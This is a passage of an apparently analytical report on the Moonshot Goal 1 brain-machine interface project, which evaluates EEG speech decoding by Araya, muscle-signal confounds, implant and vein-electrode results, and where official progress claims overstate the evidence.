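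The task extends to work with the building industry. Walking disrupts EEG recordings, so researchers cannot easily measure a site manager's concentration during an inspection. Kanai's group scanned a large building under construction twice, about a month apart, and built a virtual version that an avatar can walk through. An experienced manager could inspect the virtual site while sitting still, and the researchers could compare that person's brain activity with a beginner's. The group had not yet made this comparison at that stage.

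Sasai's and Arulkumaran's tasks together covered most of the path from a person's brain, through an AI system, to a machine. Araya was therefore central to the project's human-AI integration, although it led only a sixth of the tasks.

### Who remained in late 2026

JST's list in late 2026 has 15 people, all of whom led tasks in fiscal 2024. Eight other task leaders from that year are not on it. Rekimoto now appears under Sony CSL and Takemi under Hiroshima University.

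The middleware changed most, going from six leaders to two, neither of them from Araya. The company's remaining leaders, Akutsu and Kanai, are both in part 4, so it now visibly leads only the open platform and the project-wide planning. Speech decoding from EEG and robot control no longer have an Araya leader on the list. JST gives no reasons for the changes, and its list does not show whether Araya staff still do such work under other leaders.

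Arulkumaran left the list after fiscal 2024. In his report for that year, Kanai wrote that the task with Arulkumaran's number had closed at the end of fiscal 2023. The number is probably a mistake, because Kanai described the task as a sports project and then reported Arulkumaran's robot work for fiscal 2024.

The turnover is larger over the whole life of the project. An early team chart, from Kanai's slides bearing the project's official title, names 15 researchers, only six of whom are on the current list. The chart includes no vein devices. In late 2026, seven of the 15 leaders work on implants, vein devices or direct brain stimulation. Komamura's law group also has plans for the second half. Keio University's *IoB-S ("Internet of Brains"-Society)* (2026) describes five more years of work, starting in fiscal 2026, on law for brain technology and avatars that also covers AI.

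### Brains on a network

Kanai's early slides start with practical problems such as paralysis, fatigue and trauma, then move on to learning and communicating faster and doing many tasks at once. One slide, headed "Brain-to-AI, Brain-to-Brain Communication", shows a person looking at an apple. The person's brain signal could be turned into a spoken word, used to command an avatar or sent directly to another brain.

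The vision went well beyond what CSTI had asked for, since the original targets for Goal 1 mention neither AI nor links between brains. ATR's poster *BMI Work in Moonshot Goal 1* similarly describes the Internet of Brains as a world in which brains connect to the internet and people communicate directly with one another and with AI. The aim of connecting people with AI therefore seems to have come at least partly from the project, and the funder accepted it.

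Kanai described the idea most fully in a conversation with Michiaki Matsushima, the editor of Wired Japan. In the first part, JST's *Ryota Kanai x Michiaki Matsushima Moonshot Dialogue*, he called direct communication between brains the project's ultimate goal and compared it to telepathy. He also proposed using lucid dreams, in which sleepers know they are dreaming. He suggested that a little stimulation might produce vivid images when the outside world is shut out, and that people might one day enter each other's dreams if everyone consented, though he thought this would be difficult to achieve by 2050.

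In the second part of the dialogue, Kanai discussed a basic problem with telepathy. Different people may represent "dog" with different neurons, and one person may have a concept that another lacks. If so, a brain wired directly to another would receive signals it could not interpret. Kanai proposed using AI to translate between them. Neural networks can also learn the same thing in different internal forms, so the researchers were first trying to translate between AI systems and hoped to apply the method to brains later. Kanai wanted to find a standard protocol that would let any two brains connect.

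Matsushima doubted that translation would be enough, because each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. He cited Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk. Kanai replied with a question from consciousness research, asking whether a bat sees or hears something when its echo returns. He wanted to connect brains to find out, though he admitted that nobody knew what they would learn. This part of the conversation most clearly links his engineering to his earlier research on consciousness.

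Kanai also pointed out that a thick bundle of nerve fibres joins the two halves of the brain, and that we feel like one person. He suggested that a good enough connection between two people might remove the boundary between them. But the halves of one brain develop together, whereas two adults have spent decades learning separately, which is the problem the AI interpreter is supposed to solve. Kanai speculated that direct communication with AI and other brains could let people understand information tens of thousands to billions of times faster. He gave no calculation, and a faster connection would not by itself help people make sense of the information faster.

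Kanai said it was not clear that sharing such sensations would be useful, and that society would need firm rules about manipulating emotions and motivation. By 2024 he was presenting the work more modestly to other scientists. In *Building Trust in Neurotechnology* (Kanai, 2024), he described the aim as making brain-machine interfaces practical and warned that success depended on public trust.

The project's progress toward the larger vision is hard to follow because its terms have changed. Kanai's early term "Think Communication" later became "X-Communication". JST's *Study of issues common to the project and R&D for social implementation* (2023) defines this as an application that deciphers concepts and images in the user's mind so that the user can control robots, mobility devices or virtual avatars. In fiscal 2024 Kanai defined it as communication beyond the limits of body, brain, space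 and time. News of progress in X-Communication could therefore refer to someone steering a robot or to an attempt to copy brain activity from one mouse to another. The companion term, "Brain Assistant", has also changed in meaning, from an application that monitors health to one that helps people shop and look things up.

The official milestones are more modest. In its 2023 summary of the project, JST promised abilities for 2025 that would exceed both one person's capacity for work and "the speed of voice communication". As evidence that Goal 1 had met its own brain milestone for that year, JST published a comparison with typing on a smartphone, which is slower than talking for most people.

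The 2030 milestone is for people with physical or brain limitations to be able to extend their abilities with avatars that decode intended words and actions "with high accuracy". They should also be able to combine their avatars with other people's, if both sides agree, and take part in new cultural, artistic, sporting and educational activities. The milestone sets no figure for accuracy. It does not require a direct link between brains, since people would share experiences through their avatars. Kanai wanted direct communication between brains to be, by 2050, at least an established concept that society could use.

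## How well can a computer read speech and intention from outside the skull?

The project's 2030 milestone is to have avatars that say and do what a person merely intends, and Araya's EEG research is its most ambitious attempt to reach that milestone without surgery. The main result is impressive but comes from one man reading aloud. A computer picked out the recording of what he was saying from 512 recordings almost half the time. The evidence for imagined words is much weaker, and in Araya's study of a patient the computer used signals from facial muscles as well as EEG.

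### How Araya matches brain signals to speech

For *Scaling Law in Neural Data*, Sato, Tomeoka and colleagues (2024) recorded one healthy man for 175 hours over 48 days. He read aloud at his own pace from novels, text-based games and collections of sentences. The researchers shaved his hair and attached 128 closely spaced electrodes over the left side of his head, above areas involved in language, hearing and movement. They also recorded his voice and put electrodes around his left eye and on his lips.

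Earlier EEG studies of speech had recorded each person for a few hours at most and asked a program to choose among 13 words or fewer. Araya wanted a decoder that could cope with new phrases, so it used contrastive learning, in which a network learns which items from two kinds of data belong together. The best-known example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. Araya matched brain signals with sound instead:

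1. The researchers cut the EEG and the sound into five-second clips, so that each brain clip had a matching sound clip. They dropped clips with little speech in them.
2. A network called wav2vec 2.0, which other researchers had already trained on speech, turned each sound clip into a vector, a long list of numbers. Araya left this network unchanged.
3. A new network turned each brain clip into a vector of the same size. Before training, these numbers meant nothing.
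4. Training took 512 pairs at a time. It adjusted the brain network so that each brain vector moved closer to the vector of its own sound and away from the other 511.
5. For the test, the researchers used the last tenth of the recordings, which the network had not seen. The program compared each brain vector with 512 sound vectors and chose the closest.

The arithmetic behind the fourth step is short. Suppose there are only three pairs, and one brain vector has a similarity of 0.9 with its own sound and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two. The program takes the exponential of each number, which gives 2.46, 1.22 and 1.11, and divides the figure for the right sound by the total. The answer, 0.51, works as the probability that the network gives to the right pairing. For a batch of *N* pairs, where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between brain clip *i* and sound clip *j*, training minimises

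loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ]

The loss falls only when matching pairs become more similar relative to mismatched ones. Nobody has to transcribe the speech, because the microphone recordings serve as the labels.

### What 48.5 percent means

Given 512 clips to choose from, Araya's decoder picked the right one 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for random guessing. The right clip was among its ten closest matches 76 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. The decoder's first choice was right only 10.6 percent of the time when its sound network was Whisper, a speech recognition model, instead of wav2vec 2.0.

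The result is far above chance, but the decoder's task was easier than transcribing what the man said. It picked his sentence from a set that always included a recording of that sentence, which a person who cannot speak could not provide.

The decoder may also have used the rhythm of the speech. A five-second clip usually contains pauses, and a decoder can easily tell apart two clips with pauses in different places without recognising a word. The brain vectors carried information about pauses, since Sato and colleagues (2024) used them to tell speech from silence with 79 percent accuracy when the two were weighted equally (guessing gives 50 percent). They did not report a test on clips with matching pauses, so it is unclear how much of the 48.5 percent came from the words.

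They also trained a network to turn the brain vectors back into sound. The output resembled the man's voice, but listeners would have struggled to make out what he was saying. It scored about as well on a standard measure of distortion as speech reconstructed from implants, though the researchers warned that the scores are not directly comparable.

Kanai went further in his report for fiscal 2024 and overstated the result, writing that the EEG work had reached an accuracy in speech decoding that only invasive methods had managed before. Implants have let paralysed people produce 62 to 78 words a minute from vocabularies of up to 125,000 words, according to earlier work surveyed in *How large an effect would we have seen?* (Adeika and Osuagwu, 2026). The EEG decoder had to choose among 512 recordings of a healthy man's own voice, which is a different and much easier task.

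### More hours, better decoding

In the 2024 paper, accuracy rose quickly with more data. With about 10 hours of recordings, the amount EEG researchers typically had, the decoder's first choice was right 2.5 percent of the time. With the full training set, it was right 48.5 percent of the time, and accuracy was still rising. That set was roughly 92 hours rather than 175, after the researchers set aside test data and removed silence. The total is calculated from their report that one thirty-second of the set was 2.89 hours.

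More data could help because the network might get better at handling EEG, which varies from day to day, or simply because the training data might include more of the words in the test. By the end, 85 percent of the distinct words in the test recordings had also appeared in training. Accuracy rose with this overlap, but the overlap rose with the hours recorded, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

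The researchers also trained on only 2.9 hours of data to compare their results with an earlier study by Défossez and colleagues, which decoded speech that people heard. The paper reports conflicting figures for how often the right clip was among the ten closest of 190, with 10.5 percent in the main text and 23.9 percent in an appendix table. Both are below the 25.7 percent that Défossez and colleagues reached, so Araya's advantage seems to come from the quantity of data rather than a better method.

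Araya was early to find such scaling in brain data and may well have been first for speech production recorded by EEG, but it is unproven that it was first overall. Sato and colleagues (2024) did not claim this, saying only that their accuracy was unprecedented for decoding speech from EEG. Their paper came out in July 2024, before a 2025 paper by Banville and colleagues on scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity. But publication dates are weak evidence, since researchers often report the effect of more data inside papers about something else, and Défossez and colleagues had already drawn on recordings from 175 people in 2023.

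"Scaling law" is also a strong name for a curve based on one person's data. In AI, the term usually refers to a pattern that holds across many models and lets developers predict how the next one will perform. Nobody can yet use Araya's curve to predict how many hours a different person would need.

### The 1,000-hour dataset

Araya kept recording, and *A 1000-hour EEG–EMG–audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (Sato, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,020 hours of data from three healthy men aged 22 to 44. The dataset includes the original 175 hours, so it extends the earlier study rather than replicating it. Electromyography (EMG) records muscle activity, here from the lips and around the eye. Moonshot also paid for this work. By the time of the paper, Sato also had a post at the University of California, San Francisco, and Sasai had one at a company called Mesotron.

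| Participant | Speaking aloud (hours) | Imagined speech sessions (hours) | Listening to audiobooks (hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 32 | 635.1 | 168.5 | 10.2 | 813.8 |
| Man aged 44 | 122.5 | None | 23.7 | 146.2 |
| Man aged 22 | 60.3 | None | None | 60.3 |
| All | 817.9 | 168.5 | 33.9 | 1,020.3 |

One man accounts for about 80 percent of the hours. The totals also include pauses and other gaps. The speaking sessions contain 456.5 hours of speech, and the imagined speech sessions only 28.5 hours of imagining, in about 20,500 five-second stretches.

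This is still far more than other public speech-production datasets offer. The largest that Sato and colleagues (2026) list for comparison has more than 45 hours, also from three people. Other researchers can apply through Harvard's data repository for access to a version with disguised voices.

The dataset paper reports no decoding accuracy, so it does not show whether accuracy kept growing beyond the first 175 hours. It cites a separate study in which the team adapted a decoder to a session seven months later, using 30 minutes of new recordings, and to a second person. Both adaptations would matter a great deal for practical use, but the dataset paper gives no figures for how well the adapted decoders worked.

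### Is the computer reading the brain or the face?

Muscle signals are a particular problem when someone reads aloud, because each word needs its own pattern of jaw, lip and tongue movements. One of the muscles involved, the temporalis, closes the jaw and fans out across the side of the head, beneath where Araya put its electrodes. A decoder that learned to recognise words from muscle signals alone would fail for people who cannot move their faces, who need it most.

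Adeika and Osuagwu showed how serious the problem can be, though they did not test Araya's data. One of the three public datasets they examined has recordings of ten people saying four Spanish words aloud, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. A decoder using 128 scalp electrodes got 42 percent right, while one using only two electrodes on the lips got 74 percent. The makers of the dataset had already cleaned it with a standard method for removing such signals.

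They also tested narrow frequency bands. Movement weakens the brain's rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles a second, so a decoder that reads speech commands from the brain should find a signal in that range. For the Spanish words, accuracy there was 26 to 27 percent, barely better than guessing. Many researchers check their methods on speech aloud before moving to imagined speech, but these results suggest that a method may pass that check just by detecting lip movements.

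Araya took two precautions against this objection. First, it recorded signals from the lips and eye separately, then used a filter to estimate and subtract the part that had leaked into each scalp electrode. Second, it trained a version of the decoder on EEG from one clip mixed, in random proportions, with muscle signals from another. The network was rewarded only for matching the EEG to its sound. Relying on the muscle signals led to wrong answers, so training pushed the network to ignore them.

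To test whether this worked, they gave the decoder only muscle signals. The table shows how often the right clip was among the ten closest matches. Random guessing would put it there 2 percent of the time.

| Signal given to the decoder | Ordinary training | Training with muscle signals mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Eye electrodes | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| Upper lip | 14.6% | 4.4% |
| Lower lip | 13.8% | 4.5% |
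| Average of the three | 24.6% | 4.1% |
| Scalp EEG | 76.0% | 70.9% |

The ordinary decoder could make some use of muscle signals. After the special training, it almost lost this ability, but its accuracy with EEG fell by only five points. This is decent evidence that the decoder didn't depend on signals like those at the lips and eye.

It does not rule out muscles altogether. The researchers had no electrodes on the jaw, tongue or neck, so they could not train the network to ignore those muscles. A muscle signal also looks different at 128 places on the scalp than at one place on the lip, so a network that fails on the lip signal might still recognise the scalp pattern. A more demanding comparison would be to train a new decoder on the lip and eye signals alone, as Adeika and Osuagwu did, and see how close it came to 48.5 percent accuracy. The 2024 paper doesn't include this comparison or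 break accuracy down by frequency.

The man could also hear himself. Some of the electrodes were above the part of the brain that processes sound, so the decoder may have picked up his brain's response to his own voice. That would be a real brain signal, but it would not help someone who makes no sound.

The newer dataset shows muscle activity in the raw recordings of all three men. During speech, the EEG grew stronger with frequency between 60 and 118 cycles a second, which is typical of muscle. During pauses in the same sessions, it grew weaker with frequency. Sato and colleagues (2026) think the muscle signal got in through the reference electrode behind the ear, which the equipment uses as the baseline for all the others. When they used the average of the scalp electrodes as the reference instead, the match between the EEG and the face electrodes in this range dropped almost to chance.

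That is reassuring, but it applies only to fast activity and the three places on the face where they recorded. The researchers warn users not to treat the fast activity as coming from the brain without further checks. Their filter barely changed the average brain response to speaking, which correlated above 0.998 with the unfiltered version. Either changing the reference had already removed most of the muscle signal, or the filter doesn't catch much of what remains.

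### Imagined speech

Imagined speech would seem to avoid the problem, since the face should stay still. But a microphone can't record it, so there is no audio to check the results against. Araya therefore played the man a five-second recording of his own voice and had him repeat it in his head during the next five seconds. He pressed a key to begin each repetition, so some of the activity at the start may have come from the key press.

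Araya has compared the two kinds of speech using five words. Sato and colleagues (2026) report that similar electrodes contributed to decoding both kinds, but at different times. An abstract by Sato and colleagues, apparently an earlier report of the same work, instead describes large overlaps in timing. It also reports that the parts of an utterance that helped the EEG decoder differed from those that helped a decoder using muscle signals alone, which would be surprising if both decoders were picking up the same signal. This is some evidence of a real brain signal, but for five words and not for open conversation.

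Other groups' results give little reason for optimism. Adeika and Osuagwu cite a re-evaluation by Van Dyck, who tested seven decoders on nine datasets and found that they mostly could not tell imagined words apart. The best accuracy in telling two items apart was 62.7 percent, where guessing gives 50. Adeika and Osuagwu also cite a benchmark in which large EEG models, pretrained on thousands of hours of recordings, had no consistent advantage over a small network. This suggests that data alone may not solve the problem, though those models did not have hundreds of hours of recordings from the person they were tested on.

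High scores for imagined speech may also reflect muscle activity. In a 2020 competition to identify five imagined phrases, the winning entry was right 82.6 percent of the time. When Adeika and Osuagwu reanalyzed the competition data, their decoder's accuracy rose with frequency, from 26 percent at 8 to 13 hertz to 38 percent above 62 hertz, where muscle signals tend to dominate. People may tense their faces slightly when they imagine speaking. The dataset has no recordings from muscle electrodes, so muscle involvement is an inference from the frequencies alone.

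A map of the electrodes a decoder uses cannot show whether the signals come from the brain or from muscle. In *Decoding Covert Speech from EEG Using a Functional Areas Spatio-Temporal Transformer* (2025), the decoder relied mostly on electrodes at the left front and side of the head, which the researchers link to Broca's area, a region involved in planning speech. But some of those electrodes sit over the temporalis, a jaw muscle.

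Some failures to decode imagined speech may be due to the choice of decoder rather than the lack of a signal. Adeika and Osuagwu added an artificial effect to real recordings by weakening the brain's rhythm in a different pattern for each word. A simple decoder detected the effect when the rhythm dropped by 10 percent, about half a millionth of a volt. EEGNet, a small, widely used network, missed an effect eight times as large when trained and tested on the same person.

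### A patient who cannot speak

Araya has tested one patient, a man with a progressive neuromuscular disease who depends on a ventilator and cannot make a sound. In *A Silent Speech Decoding System from EEG and EMG*, Inoue, Sato and colleagues (2025) asked him to mouth 64 words he had chosen for their use in daily life. Eight healthy people mouthed the same words. The decoder used EEG and electrodes on the face. Random guessing would be right 1.6 percent of the time.

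Trained only on each person's own recordings, the decoder got 70.1 percent of words right for the healthy group and 13.2 percent for the patient, who had provided about an hour of data. Training it on 220 hours of recordings from everyone, including many hours of healthy people talking, raised accuracy to 95.3 percent for the healthy group and 54.5 percent for the patient. This is probably Araya's most useful result in practice, because other people's recordings made up for much of the data the patient could not provide.

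However, the study is not a test of brain reading, because the paper gives no accuracy for EEG alone and there is no way to tell what the brain signals added. Inoue and colleagues gave two reasons for the patient's lower accuracy: his mouth moved differently from healthy people's, and some words may produce the same signals at the muscle electrodes. Both explanations assume that the decoder relied heavily on muscle signals.

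The source of the signal may not matter to this patient as long as the device works. At 54.5 percent accuracy, though, nearly half the words would be wrong, and the decoder was less accurate on new days. It would be even less useful to people who have lost their last facial movements to disease, who most need a device that reads brain signals.

### Getting an EEG to work in 30 seconds

Other groups in the project chose easier targets than speech. Ushiba's group worked on calibration, the tedious process of adapting an EEG system to a new user. The rhythm of about 8 to 13 cycles a second has a slightly different frequency in each person, and a decoder tuned to the wrong frequency will miss much of the signal. The group's software starts with a rough estimate of the user's frequency and updates it with each new stretch of EEG.

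According to Kanai's report, the group tested the method on more than 100 people for a patent application. Calibration took at most 30 seconds, the estimate was within one cycle per second of the correct value, and the method suited at least 80 of them. The short calibration helps because few people at a public exhibition would sit through a long one. But the figures measure only how well the software finds a rhythm, so they can't be used to judge how well it reads an intention.

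Demonstrations with avatars do not fill this gap. The group organised a race inside the video game *Fortnite* in which people with cerebral palsy and neuromuscular diseases, along with school students, steered avatars using the group's EEG headphones. The later system also responds to leaning and looking, and its AI steers the avatar around obstacles automatically, according to JST. A smooth run on that system is therefore weak evidence of how well the EEG works.

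### When a camera does better than EEG

Kanai's own group made the comparison directly, using a public dataset of people playing table tennis while wearing EEG caps. The program had to predict, a tenth of a second before the player hit the ball, whether the shot would go left or right. Kanai's report gives each method's precision, which is the share of its predictions for a given side that were correct, and its recall, which is the share of actual shots to that side that it predicted. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both.

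| Source | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Posture, from video | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Both together | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An ordinary camera was more accurate than the EEG cap, and using both was two or three points more accurate than using the camera alone. Kanai's report cites this as evidence that EEG can make video analysis more accurate, but the same passage calls the combined result equivalent to posture alone. The report gives no margin of error, so the gain could be noise. The EEG score might also reflect movement rather than brain activity, because the player's arm, neck and head are already moving a tenth of a second before contact. However, the group used EEGNet, and a different decoder might have got better results from the same recordings.

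Because movement disrupts EEG, Koike's group put pressure sensors in people's shoes instead and had them carry boxes on a treadmill. The system recognised eight kinds of walking 72 percent of the time and three levels of danger 82 percent of the time. The walking result is better relative to chance. If the categories were equally common, it would be nearly six times as accurate as guessing, and the danger result about two and a half times.

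### Throats and fingers

Rekimoto's group also didn't record brain activity. Its system for silent speech uses a small sensor on the throat to measure skin vibrations as the user whispers. In fiscal 2024 the group added a microphone to improve recognition. Kanai's report gives no accuracy figure, so the system can't be compared with Araya's. The user must be able to whisper, so Araya's patient could not use it.

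The purpose is different too. Rekimoto wants people to be able to talk to an AI system in public without being overheard, and suggests that if the speech comes close enough to inner speech, they could use AI as an extension of the brain. This approach integrates people with AI without recording brain activity. It may reach the public sooner than the EEG work because the sensor is simple and the project reports that the technology has already led to a Japanese start-up.

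Furuya's group at Sony CSL works in the opposite direction, from machine to body. Trained pianists often reach a point where more practice no longer makes their fingers faster. Furuya built a robotic hand exoskeleton that moves the fingers at high speed, so that pianists can feel movements they cannot yet make themselves. The group reported in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that this helped them past the plateau. According to Kanai's report, 110 pianists have used the training, but the report doesn't include how much faster they became. The exoskeleton is listed there under contactless brain-machine interfaces, although it holds the hand and, in this use, reads nothing from the brain.

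The group has also used EEG in an app that students at a piano academy tried for a year. The app used slow and fast fluctuations in the signal to estimate how a student's physical and mental state was affecting their playing, with a reported accuracy of 83 percent. That figure is hard to judge because Kanai's report does not give the accuracy expected from guessing.

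## What do implants and electrodes in blood vessels add?

In Araya's EEG work, signals from the face could be mistaken for signals from the brain. Electrodes on the brain's surface largely avoid this problem. Patients with such electrodes have retrieved pictures by imagining them and caused an avatar to gesture while they tried to speak. The project's electrodes for blood vessels are at a much earlier stage. They work in pigs, but nobody has put one in a person, and the main decoding result so far carries very little information.

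### Finding a picture by imagining it

Takufumi Yanagisawa's group at Osaka University works with people who have severe epilepsy. Surgeons lay electrodes on these patients' brains to find where the seizures start, and some patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. The researchers get ECoG recordings without operating on anyone purely for research, but they have to accept the electrode positions that the surgeons chose for medical reasons.

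According to Kanai's report for fiscal 2024, the group built a system that searches two million images for one that matches what the patient has in mind:

1. The patient imagines a picture while the electrodes record.
2. A decoder turns the recording into a vector in the space of CLIP, the contrastive model that matches pictures with captions. Pictures with similar meanings have similar vectors there.
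3. The computer compares this vector with those of the two million images.
4. It shows a match within 250 milliseconds. The patient sees the picture and can adjust what they are imagining.

The library holds two million pictures, but the system only has to find any picture with the right meaning. If a twentieth of the library showed dogs, a random pick would be right one time in twenty for someone thinking of a dog. The system takes 250 milliseconds to show a picture, which may be the wrong one.

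Kanai's report lists the year's milestone of at least 80 percent control over the output as achieved, but it doesn't give the measured accuracy, the number of patients or the chance level. An accuracy of 80 percent would be modest if the patients had two kinds of picture to choose from, and much more impressive if they had a hundred.

The group's earlier study, *Voluntary control of semantic neural representations by imagery with conflicting visual stimulation*, shows how such a decoder is trained. It involved 21 people with epilepsy who had electrodes over the back or side of the brain, including areas that process vision. Seventeen of them watched an hour of short film clips, and the researchers trained a decoder to infer the kind of scene on the screen. Four patients then used a decoder in real time to change the pictures in front of them.

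Looking at a picture activates many of the same brain areas as imagining one, so a decoder may pick up what a person sees instead of what they intend. The researchers had 13 patients look at a picture from one category while imagining something from another. They concluded that people can voluntarily shift the signal even while looking at a conflicting picture. Users of a search system need this ability because they see its wrong guesses on the screen while trying to correct them.

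Decoding pictures has a medical purpose, even though other groups do well with attempted movement. Most speech implants record from the motor cortex, and Ikegawa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Text and image generation from intracranial electroencephalography using an embedding space* that its signals may deteriorate in people with ALS. In 2013, researchers at Osaka University implanted electrodes over the motor cortex of a patient with ALS, but Yanagisawa recalled in JST's *BCI Connecting Brain Function and Information Technology* (2022) that the accuracy fell short of their expectations. Visual areas might give such patients another way to communicate, although the volunteers so far have had epilepsy and could tell the researchers what they were imagining.

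Ikegawa and colleagues also used the decoded vectors to generate new pictures and sentences. Generated output needs more caution than retrieved output, because a generative model produces something plausible even when the brain signal is poor. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech implants, that a language model can dominate the neural evidence when a decoder aims at meaning instead of sounds or movements. The same concern applies to work by David Grayden's group in Melbourne, which connected ECoG recordings from six subjects to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to describe what the subjects saw.

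Yanagisawa's group has also built a version of the picture search that uses magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. Healthy volunteers can use it without surgery, although the equipment fills a room. The group has also decoded patients' movements with the help of recordings from other patients. This could be valuable because surgeons place each patient's electrodes differently and each patient provides little data.

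### An avatar that gestures

Edward Chang's group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has the project's most advanced implant for communication. One participant in its clinical trial has a sheet of 253 ECoG electrodes over the areas that control and sense movement and over part of the temporal lobe, which helps process speech. The group recorded from them while the participant silently tried to speak, tried to gesture, or tried to do both at once.

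The researchers trained one network to recognise the speech and another to recognise the gestures, then ran the two in parallel. They added a "rest" option to both, so that the system could start by itself when the participant tried to say or do something. Without this option, a decoder needs a cue from the experimenter, so it would be useless in a real conversation.

The decoded words appeared on a screen as text, and an avatar that the group had designed to look like the participant performed the gestures. The official title of Chang's task refers to control of the avatar's whole body, but the participant selected gestures rather than steering the avatar's arms. The network chose a gesture, and the computer played an animation of it lasting a few seconds. This may be the better design for conversation, because someone who wants to wave needs the avatar to wave but doesn't need to control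 each movement. The group has added more than 30 common gestures, including pointing and signs that can replace a word.

With another participant, the group decoded the 26 hand shapes and movements of the American Sign Language alphabet. Kanai's report describes the accuracy only as far above chance. Chance would be about 4 percent if the letters were equally common, so a system could be far above chance and still be wrong most of the time.

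### What Moonshot paid for

Chang was already a leading figure in the field when he joined the project in fiscal 2023. His Moonshot task extended an existing avatar system, and the gesture work is its clearest result. His group also started an American company that had raised 50 million dollars by the end of fiscal 2024. That is 7.5 billion yen at 150 yen to the dollar, more than Kanai's entire project received for five years.

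Yanagisawa's work on decoding also started before Moonshot. He had led a project under CREST, another JST program, since 2018. He was also a co-investigator on a separate project on mental imagery, led by Yukiyasu Kamitani of Kyoto University, which had a grant of 197 million yen and ran from 2020 to 2025, according to *Visualizing neural representation of mental imagery* in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants. KAKEN does not link that grant to the picture search. Still, both groups were working on brain-machine interfaces before Moonshot, so not everything they achieved can be credited to the program.

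Moonshot deserves more of the credit for the vein device. The Yanagisawa Lab's *September 12, the first paper on the intravascular EEG* (2025) attributes the technology to the program. AMED is now a second funder, supporting the device's development from June 2025 to March 2027 under a scheme for health start-ups.

### Do implants keep working?

An implant for a paralysed person has to last for years, so the project's results in monkeys matter as much as its demonstrations. After two Japanese macaques had carried surface implants made by the German company CorTec for more than two years, Yanagisawa's group could still record from the implants, decode the signals and stimulate the brain.

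Electrodes inside the brain had mixed results. Ryusuke Hayashi's group at AIST put 512 of them into the visual areas of macaques and was still recording useful responses every day six months to a year later. Yukio Nishimura's group in Tokyo recorded from single neurons in two macaques for more than a year, but the number of neurons it could detect gradually fell. The electrodes it placed deep in the brain for stimulation stopped passing current after about three months in one monkey and had failed by the end of the first month in the other.

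Nishimura's group also tried to restore movement directly. It fitted a small chip to a macaque with a spinal injury in the neck. The chip detected activity in the motor cortex and stimulated the spinal cord at the level of the injury. The monkey's paralysed thumb and forefinger bent, but its grip on a lever did not improve. The researchers suspected that the delay between detection and stimulation was wrong, and reprogrammed the chip so they could vary it.

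### Why put an electrode in a small vein?

The American company Synchron already makes the Stentrode, a mesh tube with electrodes that sits in the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain between the two halves. The part of the motor cortex beside this vein controls the feet. The areas for the hand and mouth, which provide the signals for most advanced implants, are further down the side of the brain.

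Osaka's idea is to guide the electrode from the large vein into one of its branches. These cortical veins are only two to three millimetres wide, but they run across the surface of the brain and reach the areas that the Stentrode cannot. Their walls are thin, so the electrode sits closer to the brain.

In *Microendovascular Neural Recording from Cortical and Deep Vessels*, Iwata, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in eight anaesthetised pigs. They made electrodes by stripping the coating from the ends of ordinary guide wires, which doctors use to steer catheters. Getting the wires from a vein in the groin to the large vein took a little over two hours on average, and reaching the cortical veins took about another hour. They then recorded for five minutes.

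The researchers compared recordings from the cortical veins and the large vein in five pigs. The slower brain rhythms, from 8 to 25 cycles a second, were stronger in the cortical veins. In one pig the difference was 4 decibels, or about two and a half times the power. The cortical veins also gave a more local signal. When the researchers stimulated a nerve in one foreleg and then the other, they could tell the two sides apart from the cortical vein recordings in three pigs, but from the large vein recordings in only one.

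The wires could also stimulate the brain. In one pig, a current between one pair of electrodes made the right shoulder contract, and a current between another pair moved the right side of the upper lip. Such precision could help surgeons identify areas to spare. In University of Osaka's *Less invasive brainwave recording breakthrough* (2025), Iwata mentioned epilepsy first among the method's uses. An electrode that stays in for days is easier to justify than one that must last for decades.

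The University of Osaka goes further in *Establishment of the Start-up ivec* (2026), its announcement of a company to develop the device, and says the signals are at least as accurate as those from electrodes placed by opening the skull. The evidence is weaker than that suggests. Iwata and colleagues compared the methods in two pigs. In one, they put the surface electrodes outside the brain's tough outer membrane, and the vein recording was about as strong and distinguished left from right better. In the other, they put the surface electrodes under the membrane, as in many speech implants. The vein electrode distinguished left from right about as well and recorded a larger response to the nerve stimulation, but the surface electrodes picked up significantly more fast activity, above 60 cycles a second. Decoders for surface implants rely heavily on this fast activity, and the vein device has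 yet to match those implants in recording it.

### The device itself

The guide wires stood in for the device that the Osaka researchers want to put into people, which uses thin, flexible film electrodes. Tsuyoshi Sekitani's group winds these electrodes in a spiral around a very fine guide wire or catheter. Several electrodes fit into the vessel together, so the researchers can subtract one signal from another to remove the noise that both pick up.

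Hajime Nakamura's group first tested versions with several electrodes in the large vein of nine pigs. It then tried to leave the device in seven miniature pigs and succeeded in four. The animals lived with it for up to 49 days, and the group could still record brain activity.

This is encouraging for a new device, but with four successes in only seven attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 90 percent. In the report, Kanai does not explain the three failures or say whether clots formed, and 49 days was the longest period, not the average. The Stentrode had recorded in sheep for up to 190 days.

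It is also unclear how far the 49-day result supports the case for small veins. Kanai's report says the device was in a blood vessel of the brain, while JST's review of March 2026 says it was in a cortical vein. This matters because a device in the large vein would be easier to get into place and have more room around it. The pig experiments by Iwata and colleagues do not settle the question, because they used different electrodes and the recordings lasted only minutes.

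Nakamura's group has been practising the route into human veins on models. A 3D-printed model was too stiff to be realistic, so a company made a silicone one that feels much like the veins surgeons touch during operations. Sekitani's group has sent brain signals wirelessly from circuits inside animals. It is now comparing radio with infrared for sending the data, as well as two ways of supplying power.

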